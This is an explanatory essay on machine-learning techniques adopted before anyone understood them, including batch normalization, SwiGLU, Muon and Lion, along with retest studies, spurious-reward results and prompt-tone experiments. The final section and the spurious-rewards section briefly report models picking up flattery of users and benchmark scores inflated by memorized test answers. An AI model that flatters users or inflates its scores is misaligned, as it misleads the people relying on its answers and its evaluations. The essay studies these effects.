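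The Lyon researchers have also questioned whether copying and reasoning are alternatives. In *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, Osiurak, Claidière and Federico (2022) review research on tool use and conclude that people need causal understanding even to reproduce what someone else does with a tool. If they are right, the improvement in the Lille chains also depended on understanding, even though the students' scores stayed flat.

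In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects that this depends on what "causal understanding" means. She points out that Osiurak and his co-authors first equate it with causal reasoning and technical reasoning, but later describe technical reasoning as only one kind of causal reasoning. It is also unclear whether they think technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to physical things. If it is ordinary reasoning, their evidence shows only that people in Western countries today tend to think about tools when they use or watch them. If it is a special way of thinking, it might have evolved together with tools, but Heyes says they haven't demonstrated that it exists.

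The slider experiments give some support to the idea that ordinary reasoning is enough. People who knew they were working with a wheel made better first guesses about where to put its centre of mass, but overall they earned no more than people who saw only sliders and had to learn the pattern from their payments. The experiments used only one task, an artificial one, so a special ability might still matter for inventing something new.

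Heyes also criticizes people who think technology improves through copying. They usually define copying by its result, a change that makes one person's behaviour match another's. They say little about what happens in the copier's mind, so they can't easily show that copying involves no understanding.

The wheel researchers also used "understanding" to mean different things. Choosing the faster of two wheels requires applying a rule to a new case, and writing a theory requires stating a rule, but a person can do both without knowing the mechanism. A volunteer in Gothenburg could get full marks for inertia by writing that the weights should be close to the axle, even if she had read this in the previous person's note and had no idea why it was true.

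## Which machine-learning techniques were adopted before they were explained?

Machine-learning researchers often work like the volunteers with the wheel. They change a feature of a model, test it and keep the change if the score improves, whether or not they know why. But the wheel had only four weights to move, while the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI company, has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers.

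Batch normalization, gated layers and the Muon optimizer all spread because they improved results. Later experiments contradicted the original explanation for batch normalization. Gated layers were introduced without an explanation, and researchers have now proposed at least eight explanations for Muon.

### Batch normalization

Networks usually train on a small group of examples at a time, called a mini-batch. Batch normalization takes the values that one unit produces for the examples in a mini-batch and puts them on a standard scale. It replaces each value x with

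y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the values, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before γ and β come in. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can return to the original scale if that works better.

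*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) added normalization layers to one of the best image classifiers of the time. The modified classifier matched the original's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Combining several such networks then beat the best published result on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

"Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift" (2015) introduced layers that normalize their inputs, and its title gives the proposed explanation for why they speed up training. Internal covariate shift is the change in a layer's inputs as the weights of earlier layers change at every step, which means the layer has to keep adjusting. Researchers had long known that networks train faster when the data entering the first layer have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it was reasonable to expect normalization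 to help in later layers too. But faster training was only weak evidence for this explanation, since the new layers could have helped in some other way.

Ioffe and Szegedy understood some of the mechanics well. In early experiments, they left normalization out of the gradient calculation, and some of the model's parameters grew without limit. They worked out that, to reduce the loss, the optimizer increased a constant added to the values, but normalization then subtracted the mean, which cancelled the change. The loss stayed the same, so the optimizer kept increasing the constant. They fixed this by including normalization in the gradient calculation.

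Other researchers soon took the explanation for granted. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and offers another way to solve it. By 2018 more than 6,000 papers had cited batch normalization, and most deep-learning models used it by default.

### The noise experiment

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the normalized values differently at every step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and both did much better than the plain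 one. If stable inputs were the reason for the gain, the noise should have removed it.

Because the mean and variance of a layer's inputs may be a poor measure of the shift, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when they updated all the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. A simplified 25-layer network had almost no shift without batch normalization, but with it, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated.

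Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient changes less as the weights move. The optimizer can then take larger steps, because the slope at the start of a step is still roughly right at the end. Early in training, gradients were nearly 100 times more predictable in this sense with batch normalization than without it. Santurkar and colleagues also proved that adding a batch normalization layer smooths the loss under certain conditions.

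Other ways to rescale the values, such as dividing by the average absolute value instead of the standard deviation, worked about as well and also made the loss smoother. But the layers' inputs shifted more than in a network with no normalization, which is further evidence against the original explanation that normalization works by reducing these shifts. The results are only moderate evidence that smoothness is the cause, because these methods have other things in common.

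*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the noise experiment as strong evidence but proposes a different cause. Normalization separates the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction, so the optimizer can adjust the two independently. Weight normalization, a simpler technique, also does this and speeds up training similarly. Researchers were still proposing explanations in 2025, when *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* attributed the benefit to control of a network's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can fit.

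Even batch normalization's best-known weakness, its poor performance with very small mini-batches, is only partly understood. The usual explanation is that the averages of small mini-batches differ from the fixed averages that the network uses after training. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) found this explanation incomplete. Mini-batch averages can also carry information between distant parts of an image, and the network can no longer pass information this way when it switches to fixed averages.

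Despite all this, people still use the original explanation. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without batch normalization, later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping a layer's outputs centred on zero, partly because this could reduce internal covariate shift. An engineer who believes the explanation can still use batch normalization successfully. The explanation is more likely to mislead someone who is designing a replacement and concentrates on keeping the inputs stable.

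### What replaced batch normalization

Batch normalization is still popular for images, but *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that it depends on the size of the mini-batch, while several later variants do not. Language models mostly use two of these variants, layer normalization and RMSNorm. Both work on the numbers that represent a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the other examples in the mini-batch don't matter. RMSNorm is the simpler:

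y = γ × x / √(mean of x² + ε)

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models that use RMSNorm. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, as layer normalization does, so that step turned out to be unnecessary, at least in these models.

Zhu and colleagues went on to remove normalization altogether. They first plotted what went into layer-normalization layers in trained networks against what came out. About 99% of the values lay along a nearly straight line, but the layers squashed the extreme ones, so that the whole plot often looked like an S. They then replaced each normalization layer with

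y = γ × tanh(αx) + β

where tanh is an S-shaped function whose output always stays between −1 and 1, and training adjusts α. This calculates no averages at all. In LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion weights, the average score on 15 tasks was the same to three decimal places, and the training loss differed by at most 0.01.

This suggests that normalization helps mainly by squashing extreme values. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is good evidence. However, the largest image generator did slightly worse with tanh, and the starting value of α had to be retuned for the language models.

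### Gated layers

A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates between layers that combine information from different tokens and layers that process each token separately. Shazeer changed the second kind. If x is the list of numbers for one token and the Ws and V are matrices of weights, the ordinary and gated versions are

ordinary: f(xW₁) W₂

gated: (f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

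where ⊗ means multiplying two lists number by number. In the version called SwiGLU, f is a function called Swish, which turns z into z / (1 + e^−z).

The gated layer needs three matrices instead of two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer kept the number of weights equal by cutting the width of the gated layer's middle part from 3,072 to 2,048 (3 × 2,048 = 2 × 3,072). The table gives the loss on held-out text after full training.

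| Function f | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (replaces negative numbers with 0) | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU (a smoother version of ReLU) | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | Not tested | 1.648 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Shazeer also trained four shorter runs of each design, and the standard deviation between runs of the same design was 0.01 or less. At that stage the gated GELU layer was ahead of the ordinary ReLU layer by 0.055. The benchmark results were less clear. SwiGLU averaged 84.36 on GLUE, compared with 83.80 for the ordinary ReLU layer, and the standard deviation between runs in earlier work was about 0.24.

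In the table, even a gated layer with no function f beat every ordinary layer, so most of the benefit comes from the multiplication. Shazeer therefore had good evidence about what worked, and his remark about "divine benevolence" concerned only why it worked.

SwiGLU has since become the usual choice in openly released language models, including DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek's engineers suggest replacing it for efficiency, because its Swish function requires an exponential and a division, which slow the chip down. They would prefer a function that needs neither.

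### How gating might speed up training

Lyu and colleagues presented their explanation at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts with a table called the neural tangent kernel, which has an entry for every pair of training examples. The entry is large if changing the weights to alter the network's output on one example also alters its output on the other. When many pairs of different examples have large entries, the optimizer has trouble correcting their errors separately.

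The kernel's condition number, κ, measures how bad this problem is. Training removes some components of the error faster than others, and κ is the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest. For gradient descent,

loss after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × starting loss

so the number of steps needed is at most about κ × ln(starting loss / target loss). Cutting the loss to 1% of its starting value takes at most about 4.6κ steps.

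Lyu and colleagues showed that gating multiplies each entry in the kernel by a measure of how similar the two inputs are. Two random inputs with many numbers in them are almost unrelated, so the entries for different examples shrink towards zero. The entry for an example paired with itself hardly changes. As a result,

without gating: κ is of order n/d

with gating: κ is of order n/d²

where n is the number of training examples and d is how many numbers each input contains. With a million examples and d = 100, for instance, κ would fall from about 10,000 to about 100. The limit on the number of steps would then fall from about 46,000 to 460, if we ignore constant factors.

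Real speed-ups are much smaller. In Shazeer's experiment d would be 768, but after 65,536 steps his best gated model still had a loss of 1.942. The ordinary ReLU model reached 1.677 in 524,288 steps, so gating did not make training even eight times faster. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which gives a worst-case limit under strong assumptions:

- The network has only two layers.
- The function f is ReLU, while most language models use Swish.
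- The inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. Real text has far more structure.
- The network is in the "kernel regime", which means that it is so wide that each weight barely moves and the kernel stays the same throughout training.

The last assumption is probably the most serious, because large language models change their internal representations a great deal as they train.

There is some evidence that the explanation applies more widely. When Lyu and colleagues added gating to an image model and to GPT-2, an early language model, the condition number fell in both. Their theory also predicts that an ordinary network will lead at first and a gated one will overtake it later, which they saw in two-layer networks trained on random data and on handwritten digits. Larger steps reduced the ordinary network's early lead, as the theory predicts. So gating probably improves the condition number,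 but nobody has shown how much of SwiGLU's advantage in a large language model this explains.

### The Muon optimizer

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and Muon updates each matrix as a whole. If W is a matrix of weights and G is its gradient, each step is

M ← G + ξ × M

W ← W − η × orth(M)

The first line keeps a running total of gradients, in which older ones fade at a rate set by ξ. The second line moves the weights by a step of size η. A matrix stretches its inputs along certain directions by amounts called singular values. The new part, orth(M), keeps the directions of M but sets all its singular values to 1. If the singular values of M are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary update changes the weights 100 times more along the first direction than along the third, while Muon changes them equally along all three.

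Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long, so Muon repeats a short formula that pushes each singular value s towards 1:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. The third round takes it back down to 0.71, because the formula is fast but doesn't settle. DeepSeek's engineers run it for eight rounds and then use a gentler formula for two, which brings the values very close to 1.

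Muon is an optimizer that became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that Muon trained the model much faster there than other optimizers. Large companies then adopted it. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash among the language models trained with it.

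DeepSeek's engineers say they use Muon because it makes training faster and more stable. They kept the previous standard, AdamW, for a few parts of the model, such as the one that turns tokens into numbers. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately.

DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), changes how Muon is applied. Transformers have several "attention heads", which track different relationships between tokens, and DeepSeek now applies Muon to each head's weights separately. The report gives the brief reason that each head then gets its own correction, and also notes that the makers of GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 saw the same advantage. The decision therefore combines success-biased copying with some reasoning.

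### Competing explanations of Muon

Researchers know exactly what Muon does to an update, but they disagree about why such updates train a network faster. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists seven existing interpretations and adds an eighth. The table describes five of the eight.

| Explanation | Why Muon would train networks faster |
|---|---|
| Steepest descent | If no direction may change by more than a fixed amount, Muon's update reduces the loss fastest |
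| Curvature | Muon's steps lose less of their benefit to bends in the loss than Adam's do |
| Rare directions | Strong patterns in the gradient no longer drown out weak but important ones |
| Gradient alignment | Muon balances agreement with the gradient against how far the loss can fall in a direction |
| Implicit residual connection | Muon's updates preserve information that later layers can use |

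Supporters of the gradient-alignment explanation also argue that exact orthogonalization isn't the only cause of Muon's behaviour. If they are right, DeepSeek may be keeping its two extra rounds even though they don't help.

Huang argues that several explanations can be valid at once, and that each is useful if it suggests new optimizers to try. This is fair, since some of them describe the same calculation in different mathematical terms. But an explanation still has to pass the experiments it suggests, and Huang's own test was small. He trained the first of two layers with either Muon or plain gradient descent, froze it, and trained the second with plain gradient descent. The second layer needed 13,321 steps after Muon and 13,436 after gradient descent, a difference of less than 1%. When he trained both layers together, using Muon on the first took about 12% fewer steps. Both layers were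 linear, so this is weak evidence about language models.

Shen and colleagues report that Muon is often fast early in training and slow later, and they object that most existing explanations account only for the early speed. They attribute both to the fixed size of Muon's steps. If a single weight is 10 units from its best value, steps of 0.7 bring it to within 0.2 in 14 steps, but then it jumps back and forth between 0.2 on one side and 0.5 on the other. An optimizer that removes 20% of the remaining distance at each step is still 0.44 away after 14 steps, but only 0.01 away after 30. Engineers can shrink Muon's steps during training, but they have to get the timing right.

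This explanation implies that training should start with Muon and finish with another optimizer. Shen and colleagues tried this on a language model with 250 million weights. In runs of 20,000 steps, switching from Muon to AdamW near the end gave a lower final loss than using Muon throughout, even when Muon's steps shrank on a schedule. This is better evidence than Huang's because the explanation led to a change that worked. But the model was thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V4, and gains in speed often shrink when other teams retest them.

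Dragutinović and colleagues studied how Muon, an optimizer that speeds up training, affects what a network learns. With plain gradient descent, a network tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first and then weaker ones, while with Muon it learns them all at once. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which one bright pixel also gave away the answer. The network trained with gradient descent relied mostly on the digit's shape, but the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel, which would be useless on ordinary images. When they made the pixel bright enough, Muon did better, because the network trained with gradient descent then learned the pixel first. People who choose an optimizer for its speed may therefore be unknowingly affecting what their model learns.

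Researchers don't yet know why the optimizer Muon remains stable. With optimizers like Adam, the curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches a threshold that depends on the step size, then stay near it. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained a small image classifier with Muon, the curvature passed this threshold but training continued normally. They suspect that Muon's updates rarely point in the directions where the loss curves most, but they didn't test this, and they leave the true limit an open question.

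### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at NIPS, then the field's largest conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyes and glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was acceptable for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affected health care or public debate. One of his main examples was batch normalization. He complained that people said it worked by reducing internal covariate shift, when nobody had shown why reducing it would help or even clearly defined the term.

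Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied online that the charge was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was good, but said that inventing techniques was also a goal, and that theory usually came later. The telescope came before the theory of optics, for example, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that insisting on theory had done harm before, when researchers neglected neural networks for more than a decade despite good results.

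Rahimi was right about batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues published their experiment about five months after the speech. The experiment needed only a standard network and a small, widely available image dataset, so other researchers could have run it in 2015. They had little reason to, because the technique worked and already had a plausible explanation.

LeCun was right that practice can come first. If researchers had waited for a correct theory, they would have gone years without a very useful technique and might never have found the theory. He later co-wrote *Transformers without Normalization*, whose idea came from observing what normalization layers did in networks that already worked. LeCun's historical examples are less helpful on Rahimi's worry about safety, because a telescope that nobody understands can't do much damage. Early steam engines are a better comparison because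 their boilers sometimes exploded.

### Techniques found by automated search

Some techniques come from computer searches that try many candidates and keep the best. One is Swish, the function in SwiGLU, which Shazeer credits to *Searching for Activation Functions*, a 2017 paper by Ramachandran, Zoph and Le. In Shazeer's own experiment, Swish was the worst of the three functions in an ordinary layer and nearly the best in a gated one, so a feature's value can depend on what surrounds it.

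The Lion optimizer came from a larger search, which a Google team led by Xiangning Chen described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). The computer started from AdamW, written as a short program, and made random changes to it. It tested the results on small training tasks and made further changes to the programs that did best. The winning program contained steps that made little or no difference, which the researchers removed by hand. These were passenger features, and the team could find them because it could test each step separately. What remained was very simple:

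W ← W − η × (sign(β₁M + (1 − β₁)G) + λW)

Here M is an average of past gradients, and "sign" replaces every positive number with 1 and every negative number with −1. Lion therefore moves every weight by the same amount, apart from the effect of the last term, which slowly shrinks the weights.

The team offered a partial explanation, that the sign function adds noise, which can help a network do well on new data. Within the year, other researchers found a fuller one. They showed that Lion, though no person designed it, in effect minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. Similar mathematics also helped people understand Muon, a human-designed optimizer. One of the interpretations on Huang's list treats Muon as a method for minimizing the loss within limits on the weight matrices.

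A search can also start with some understanding. Chen, Lu and colleagues wanted an S-shaped function that would work better than tanh as a replacement for normalization. Before searching, they changed one property of the functions at a time and measured how well an image classifier trained. It failed to train when they moved the function too far off centre or made it flat over a wide range around zero. It also failed when the function's output could grow in proportion to the input, but it trained when they limited the same function to a fixed range. Functions that rose and then fell again trained, but gave worse results.

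Chen and colleagues then searched among functions with the right properties and chose erf, the S-shaped curve that comes from adding up the area under a bell curve. The classifier reached 82.8% accuracy with erf, compared with 82.5% with tanh and 82.3% with layer normalization. They could therefore say which properties a good function needs. They also found that networks with erf fit their training data less closely than networks with normalization, so the gain comes from doing better on new data. It is less clear why erf has this effect.

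AI agents now do some of this searching. Unlike the program that found Lion, they can write down why they expect a method to work, so people can check their reasons. But an agent could also try many variants, keep the best, and write a plausible reason afterwards. Testing its predictions is therefore safer than relying on its explanations, as it is with human makers.

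## Do unexplained machine-learning techniques still work when tested again?

Batch normalization, gated layers and Muon are well known because they spread, so we can't use them to estimate how often a technique with a good first score turns out to be useful. Researchers who try many ideas and keep whatever scores better will keep some that do nothing, as the earlier arithmetic on noisy measurements showed. Identifying those requires testing the techniques again.

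There are three main ways to do this:

- An ablation, which removes the technique, can expose passenger features.
- A transfer test adds the technique to a different model, task or code base (the software in which a team builds and trains its models). It can expose techniques that work only where someone first found them.
- A tuned-baseline test spends as much effort on the old method's settings, such as the step size, as on the new one's. It can expose gains that came from the extra effort.

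### Changes to the Transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They implemented the changes in one code base and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million weights, in most cases keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation about the same. The models first learned to fill in missing text, then trained on language understanding, summarization and question answering. The team also trained each design separately to translate English into German.

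Of the 51 variants with reported results, only 15 finished the first stage with a lower loss than the standard model, and four of those were ahead by 0.01 or less. All five kinds of gated layer were among the 15.

| Change to the standard model | Loss on held-out text | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| Gated layer with no function f | 1.798 | 75.34 |
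| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| GELU without a gate | 1.838 | 75.79 |
| Swish without a gate | 1.847 | 73.77 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 1.863 | 73.67 |
| Universal Transformer (applies one layer repeatedly) | 2.053 | 70.13 |

The loss is probably more reliable than the SuperGLUE score. GELU had the same loss as the standard model but scored four points higher on SuperGLUE, so a lead of that size may be partly luck.

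The gated layers did well, but Shazeer co-authored the retest, and its training task was much like the one in his own experiment. For gated layers, the retest was closer to a repeat of that experiment than to a test of whether the result transfers to different tasks.

Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the code base the team was using. The last group suggests that some techniques may depend on details of the software. Among other explanations, Narang and colleagues considered that they might have rebuilt some techniques wrongly, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the work. All six who replied said it was correct.

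Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because the team deliberately used the same settings for almost every variant. However, they tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which lowered its loss after a short training run from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard model's 2.182. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without delicate tuning. That makes sense for an engineer with little time to tune. But the settings came from earlier work on fairly standard Transformers, which probably gave the standard model an advantage.

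### Optimizers

Tuning matters even more when researchers compare optimizers. Many studies had reported optimizers up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took an AdamW recipe that several of those studies had used as their baseline and found that, for a model with 100 million weights, changing the step size alone could make training up to twice as fast. An optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as this recipe but no better than AdamW with a good step size.

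Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay (the setting that controls how fast the weights shrink) of about 0.6, while AdamW needs about 0.1. So Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They then calculated

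speed-up = text AdamW needs to reach a certain loss / text the other optimizer needs

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For Muon and similar optimizers, the speed-up fell from as much as 1.4 times in the smallest models, with 130 million weights, to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better benchmark results: the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues projected that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in models with 7 billion weights.

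They also found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training, so the optimizer that leads in a comparison made halfway through may not be the best at the end. This fits Shen and colleagues' observation that Muon is often fast early and slow later.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the decline. Large models cost too much to tune thoroughly, so researchers use rules to work out their settings from smaller models. With a bad rule, a good optimizer will seem to get worse as models grow. Muon's speed-up stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights with the rules that Qiu and colleagues recommend, but quickly disappeared with the wrong ones.

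Small mistakes in tuning have large effects on these figures because the loss falls slowly as computing increases. If the loss is proportional to computing^−0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% in computing. Wen and colleagues used a rule to choose the settings for their largest models, and the full search they ran to check that rule used AdamW. Muon's settings may have been slightly worse, which would be enough to explain much of the disagreement.

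Both teams estimated Muon's advantage at well below a factor of two. Neither team trained a model even a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4, so it is still uncertain how large the advantage is in commercial models.

### Mathematics scores that rose with random rewards

A technique can also raise a score for a different reason from the one its users suppose. A common way to improve a language model's mathematics is to have it write several answers to each problem and reward the correct ones. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

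advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
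|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen nearly three quarters of the 29-point gain it got from correct ones. Anyone who had tested only correct rewards would have credited them with the whole gain. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, a set of problems written after Qwen's training data were collected, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed Qwen's score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

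Shao and colleagues think random rewards strengthened a habit that Qwen already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. When the team made the model without this training begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. This is good evidence that the habit helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

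Random rewards should cancel out on average, so it is less obvious how they could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a limit that stops training from rewarding a token further once its probability has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%, in one round. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit never holds it back. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already does often. When the team switched clipping off, they did not see the same rise in the use of code or in scores, though some runs improved by chance. The abstract of the paper's February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation.

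Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same ablation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got the opposite result. Their Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to training was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part's. Both teams found that results varied widely between runs, so a handful of runs is weak evidence for or against clipping.

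Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards do less damage to models that are already strong. If a model writes 16 answers and n are right, the expected damage is n × (16 − n) / 16, which is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right, so the formula alone can't explain why weak models don't benefit. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers.

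Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark released later, it completed none. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards reliably improved its performance. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the recall of memorized answers in a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards to a few middle layers. Changing the strength of certain signals there increased or reduced the model's reliance on memory.

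Memorization explains a lot about Qwen's results on MATH-500, but random rewards can also help on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of OLMo, from just before and just after its developers switched to more carefully chosen training data. They trained each version 16 times, using identical answers and identical random rewards for both. On newly generated problems, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, while the earlier one rose from 2.5% to 9.5%. The average gains were only 4.5 points for the later version and 0.6 for the earlier one. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to improve a model, but an occasional jump of 66 points is far too large to be measurement error. The later version seems to have already been close to being able to solve the problems.

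Some of the original gain may also have come from baseline scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on this kind of training, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than standard evaluations did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made the Qwen model score much lower before this training. Much of its apparent improvement only brought it up to the score it could already get without that format.

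*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, leaves the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Habit, memory and format could all have contributed. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including a control group with random rewards, which is an easy way to find out how much of a gain depends on correct rewards.

### Threats, tips and politeness

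People who use language models share techniques for getting better answers, such as saying "please", promising a tip or making a threat. These are quick to try, but one better answer is weak evidence that a technique works, because the same model may answer the same question differently each time.

Studies of politeness in prompts have reached conflicting conclusions. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) reported that rude prompts can make models perform worse, while *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reported that rude prompts improved performance on multiple-choice questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that it was hard to predict which. In a later report, the Wharton group tested threatening models and offering them tips on difficult benchmark questions, and found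 that neither generally had a significant effect on the overall score.

The differences can be tiny when researchers ask enough questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 570 questions, with ten runs for each tone:

| Tone | Average score | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 88.70% | 88.25% to 89.65% |
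| Sycophantic | 88.63% | 88.07% to 89.30% |
| Very polite | 88.47% | 87.72% to 89.82% |

The best and worst averages differed by 0.23 points, or about one question in 570. Runs with the same very polite prompts differed by up to 2.1 points, or 12 questions. Someone who tried each tone once could easily have mistaken luck for an effect of tone.

Some prompt wordings have large effects, but these may not transfer to other models. The sentence about Python that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Shao and colleagues also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could improve the Qwen model's score considerably. A user who had added a polite request instead might have wrongly credited the politeness for the improvement.

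### What an ablation cannot show

Even a careful ablation can miss a useful component if another component makes up for its loss. Suppose an engineer trains a network with both dropout and weight decay, and either one is enough to stop it from memorizing its training data. Its scores might look like this:

| | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 80 | 80 |
| Without dropout | 80 | 60 |

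Suppose an engineer's network scores 80 with both dropout and weight decay. The score stays at 80 if she removes only dropout or only weight decay. She may conclude that neither one helps, remove both, and lose 20 points. To discover the problem in advance, she would have to test the network with both removed. A system with ten components has 45 such pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so engineers can rarely test them all when each test means training a large model.

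When a researcher removes a component to test whether it matters, the result depends on how she removes it. If she cuts it out of a trained network, the score may collapse because the other parts had adjusted to it, even though a network trained without it would have done just as well. If she trains a new network without it, other parts may learn to do its job. Training a new network shows whether the component is needed, but not what it did in the original network.

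A component may also have more than one effect, and these may appear at different times. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama with random rewards and no clipping. In the first 100 steps its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6%, so clipping looked unnecessary. Around step 150 the gradients became enormous and the score dropped sharply.

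## How do unexplained traits of AI models arise and persist?

Engineers choose techniques such as gating and Muon, even if they can't explain why they work. But training also gives models traits that nobody chose, such as a tendency to flatter users or to overuse certain words. Developers often notice these traits only after release and then have to trace the cause.

Some traits become common because they directly raise the scores used in training. If the people who rate a model's answers enjoy compliments, they give higher scores to answers with compliments, and training makes compliments more likely.

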